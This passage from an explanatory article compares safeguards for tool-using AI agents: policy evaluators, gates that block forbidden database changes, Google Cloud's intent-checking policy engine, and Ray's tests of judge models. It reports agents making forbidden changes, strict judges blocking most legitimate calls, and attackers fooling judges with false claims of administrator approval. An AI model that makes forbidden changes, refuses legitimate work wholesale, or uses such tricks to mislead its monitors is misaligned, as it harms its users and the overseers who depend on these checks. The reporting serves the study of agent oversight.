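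In a harder test, the boundary evaluator caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. Native scoring caught 40. In 25 of the 29 episodes that the boundary evaluator missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The $300 posted to the travel account is a mistake of this kind.

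Even people found policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators agreed on 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after they narrowed the question to whether the final result complied. On this question, none of the four evaluators did better than a rule that always answers "compliant", which would have matched an estimated 68.8% of the final labels. Im also cites another study of the airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct, so an outcome check would miss those violations.

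### What the result on gates can support

Im also tested whether safeguards, or gates, prevented forbidden changes. Without them, agents made such changes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). All but two of those episodes were in the airline tasks.

Each arrangement of the gates added to the one before. In the first, GPT-4.1 mini checked each proposed change against the policy, but the software only recorded the violations it flagged. In the next, the agent also received the flagged violations and could try again up to twice, after which its last attempt went through even if it failed the check. Only the full arrangement could block a change and end the episode.

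Im compared episodes under the full arrangement to episodes without gates, task by task, for each combination of domain and agent model. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Among the matched pairs of episodes, 21 had a forbidden change only without the gates and 15 only with them. The largest difference in the airline tasks was for GPT-4.1 mini, with 11 pairs against 4. For GPT-4.1 in the retail tasks, the gates seemed to do harm. With the gates, 17 outcomes changed from success to failure on the boundary evaluator and 4 changed from failure to success, though this difference wasn't significant either.

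These gates, as built, didn't produce a detectable improvement on these tasks, so installing a gate isn't enough to show that it works. The gates may still have helped, since the drop from 11 to 4 could be a real benefit that the test was too small to confirm. The retail tasks had almost nothing for the gates to prevent, and safe termination, the step that ends an episode, occurred only 15 times.

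A defect in the software also affected at least some decisions. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool's result, so the model repeatedly rejected a legitimate change on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the status. In another, the software had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity. Tool results exceeded 800 characters 59.4% of the time for retail, compared with 27.5% for the airline. Im didn't fix the defect and repeat the test, so nobody knows how much of the result the defect explains.

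The experiment also provides little evidence about fixed rules. A validator that compares $740 with a limit of $500 doesn't need a model to interpret a conversation. But it could fail in a similar way if its code received an incomplete invoice record.

### A second model that judges intent

A second language model might recognise a wrong purpose where fixed rules can't. Google Cloud offers such a check, called semantic governance policies. A gateway intercepts each tool call that the agent's model proposes and sends it to a policy engine, along with the user's request, the conversation history, the list of tools and any rules the administrator has written in plain English. A model then decides whether the call matches the user's intent and complies with the rules. The call goes ahead only if it does both. Otherwise, the agent receives a denial with an explanation.

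Such a model can catch mistakes that a schema can't. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent proposes an email to a stranger, the model can detect the mismatch even if the email breaks no fixed limit. It might also detect that a laptop repair doesn't belong in the travel account. Google Cloud suggests using the product to check that somebody has approved an invoice before the agent submits it, and to enforce dollar limits on refunds.

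The verdict isn't deterministic, because the engine has a model interpret the English rules afresh for each call instead of translating them into a policy language. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same call can get different verdicts. Even without that randomness, a new version of the model or one more message in the history could change the verdict. For a $500 limit, ordinary code is cheaper and gives the same verdict every time.

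A consistent judge can also be wrong. Im's first judge almost always repeated its verdict, so running it twice would have exposed few of its mistakes. An intent check also shares some weaknesses with the agent it supervises. It reads the same false invoice date as the agent, and if the user's request is vague, such as "process what you can", it has little to compare the call with.

Ray measured the trade-off between missing attacks and blocking legitimate instructions, though not for Google's product. In one test, 23 models scored 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones. When Ray set each model's threshold to miss at most 5% of attacks, every model blocked all the instructions. With a target of 10%, one of the better models missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. The instructions were short and lacked the context of a real tool call, which probably made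 them harder to judge.

Ray also ran an agent with a small local model through 949 episodes for each arrangement, using other small models as judges.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The strict judge stopped most attacks by stopping most calls. The lenient judge interfered little, but its reduction in attacks wasn't statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 episodes, the strict judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, while 5 others succeeded only when it was present. A refusal changes what the agent tries next, so a test on recorded calls may not predict how a judge will perform in use.

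Some models can distinguish an instruction from the user from the same instruction in untrusted text. Ray tested this with 123 matched pairs that differed only in the source of the instruction. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier 96.7% of the time, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Attackers can also write text that misleads the model judging an action. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested.

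An intent check is therefore safest as an extra reason to refuse a call. Google Cloud describes its policies as a complement to access controls, which remain essential. If the validator enforces the mission first, a call that the intent check wrongly approves still can't exceed $500, and a wrongful refusal mainly leaves work unfinished. A company might prefer to send doubtful cases, such as the laptop repair, to an accountant, but it would have to build that step itself because Google's engine returns only "allow" or "deny".
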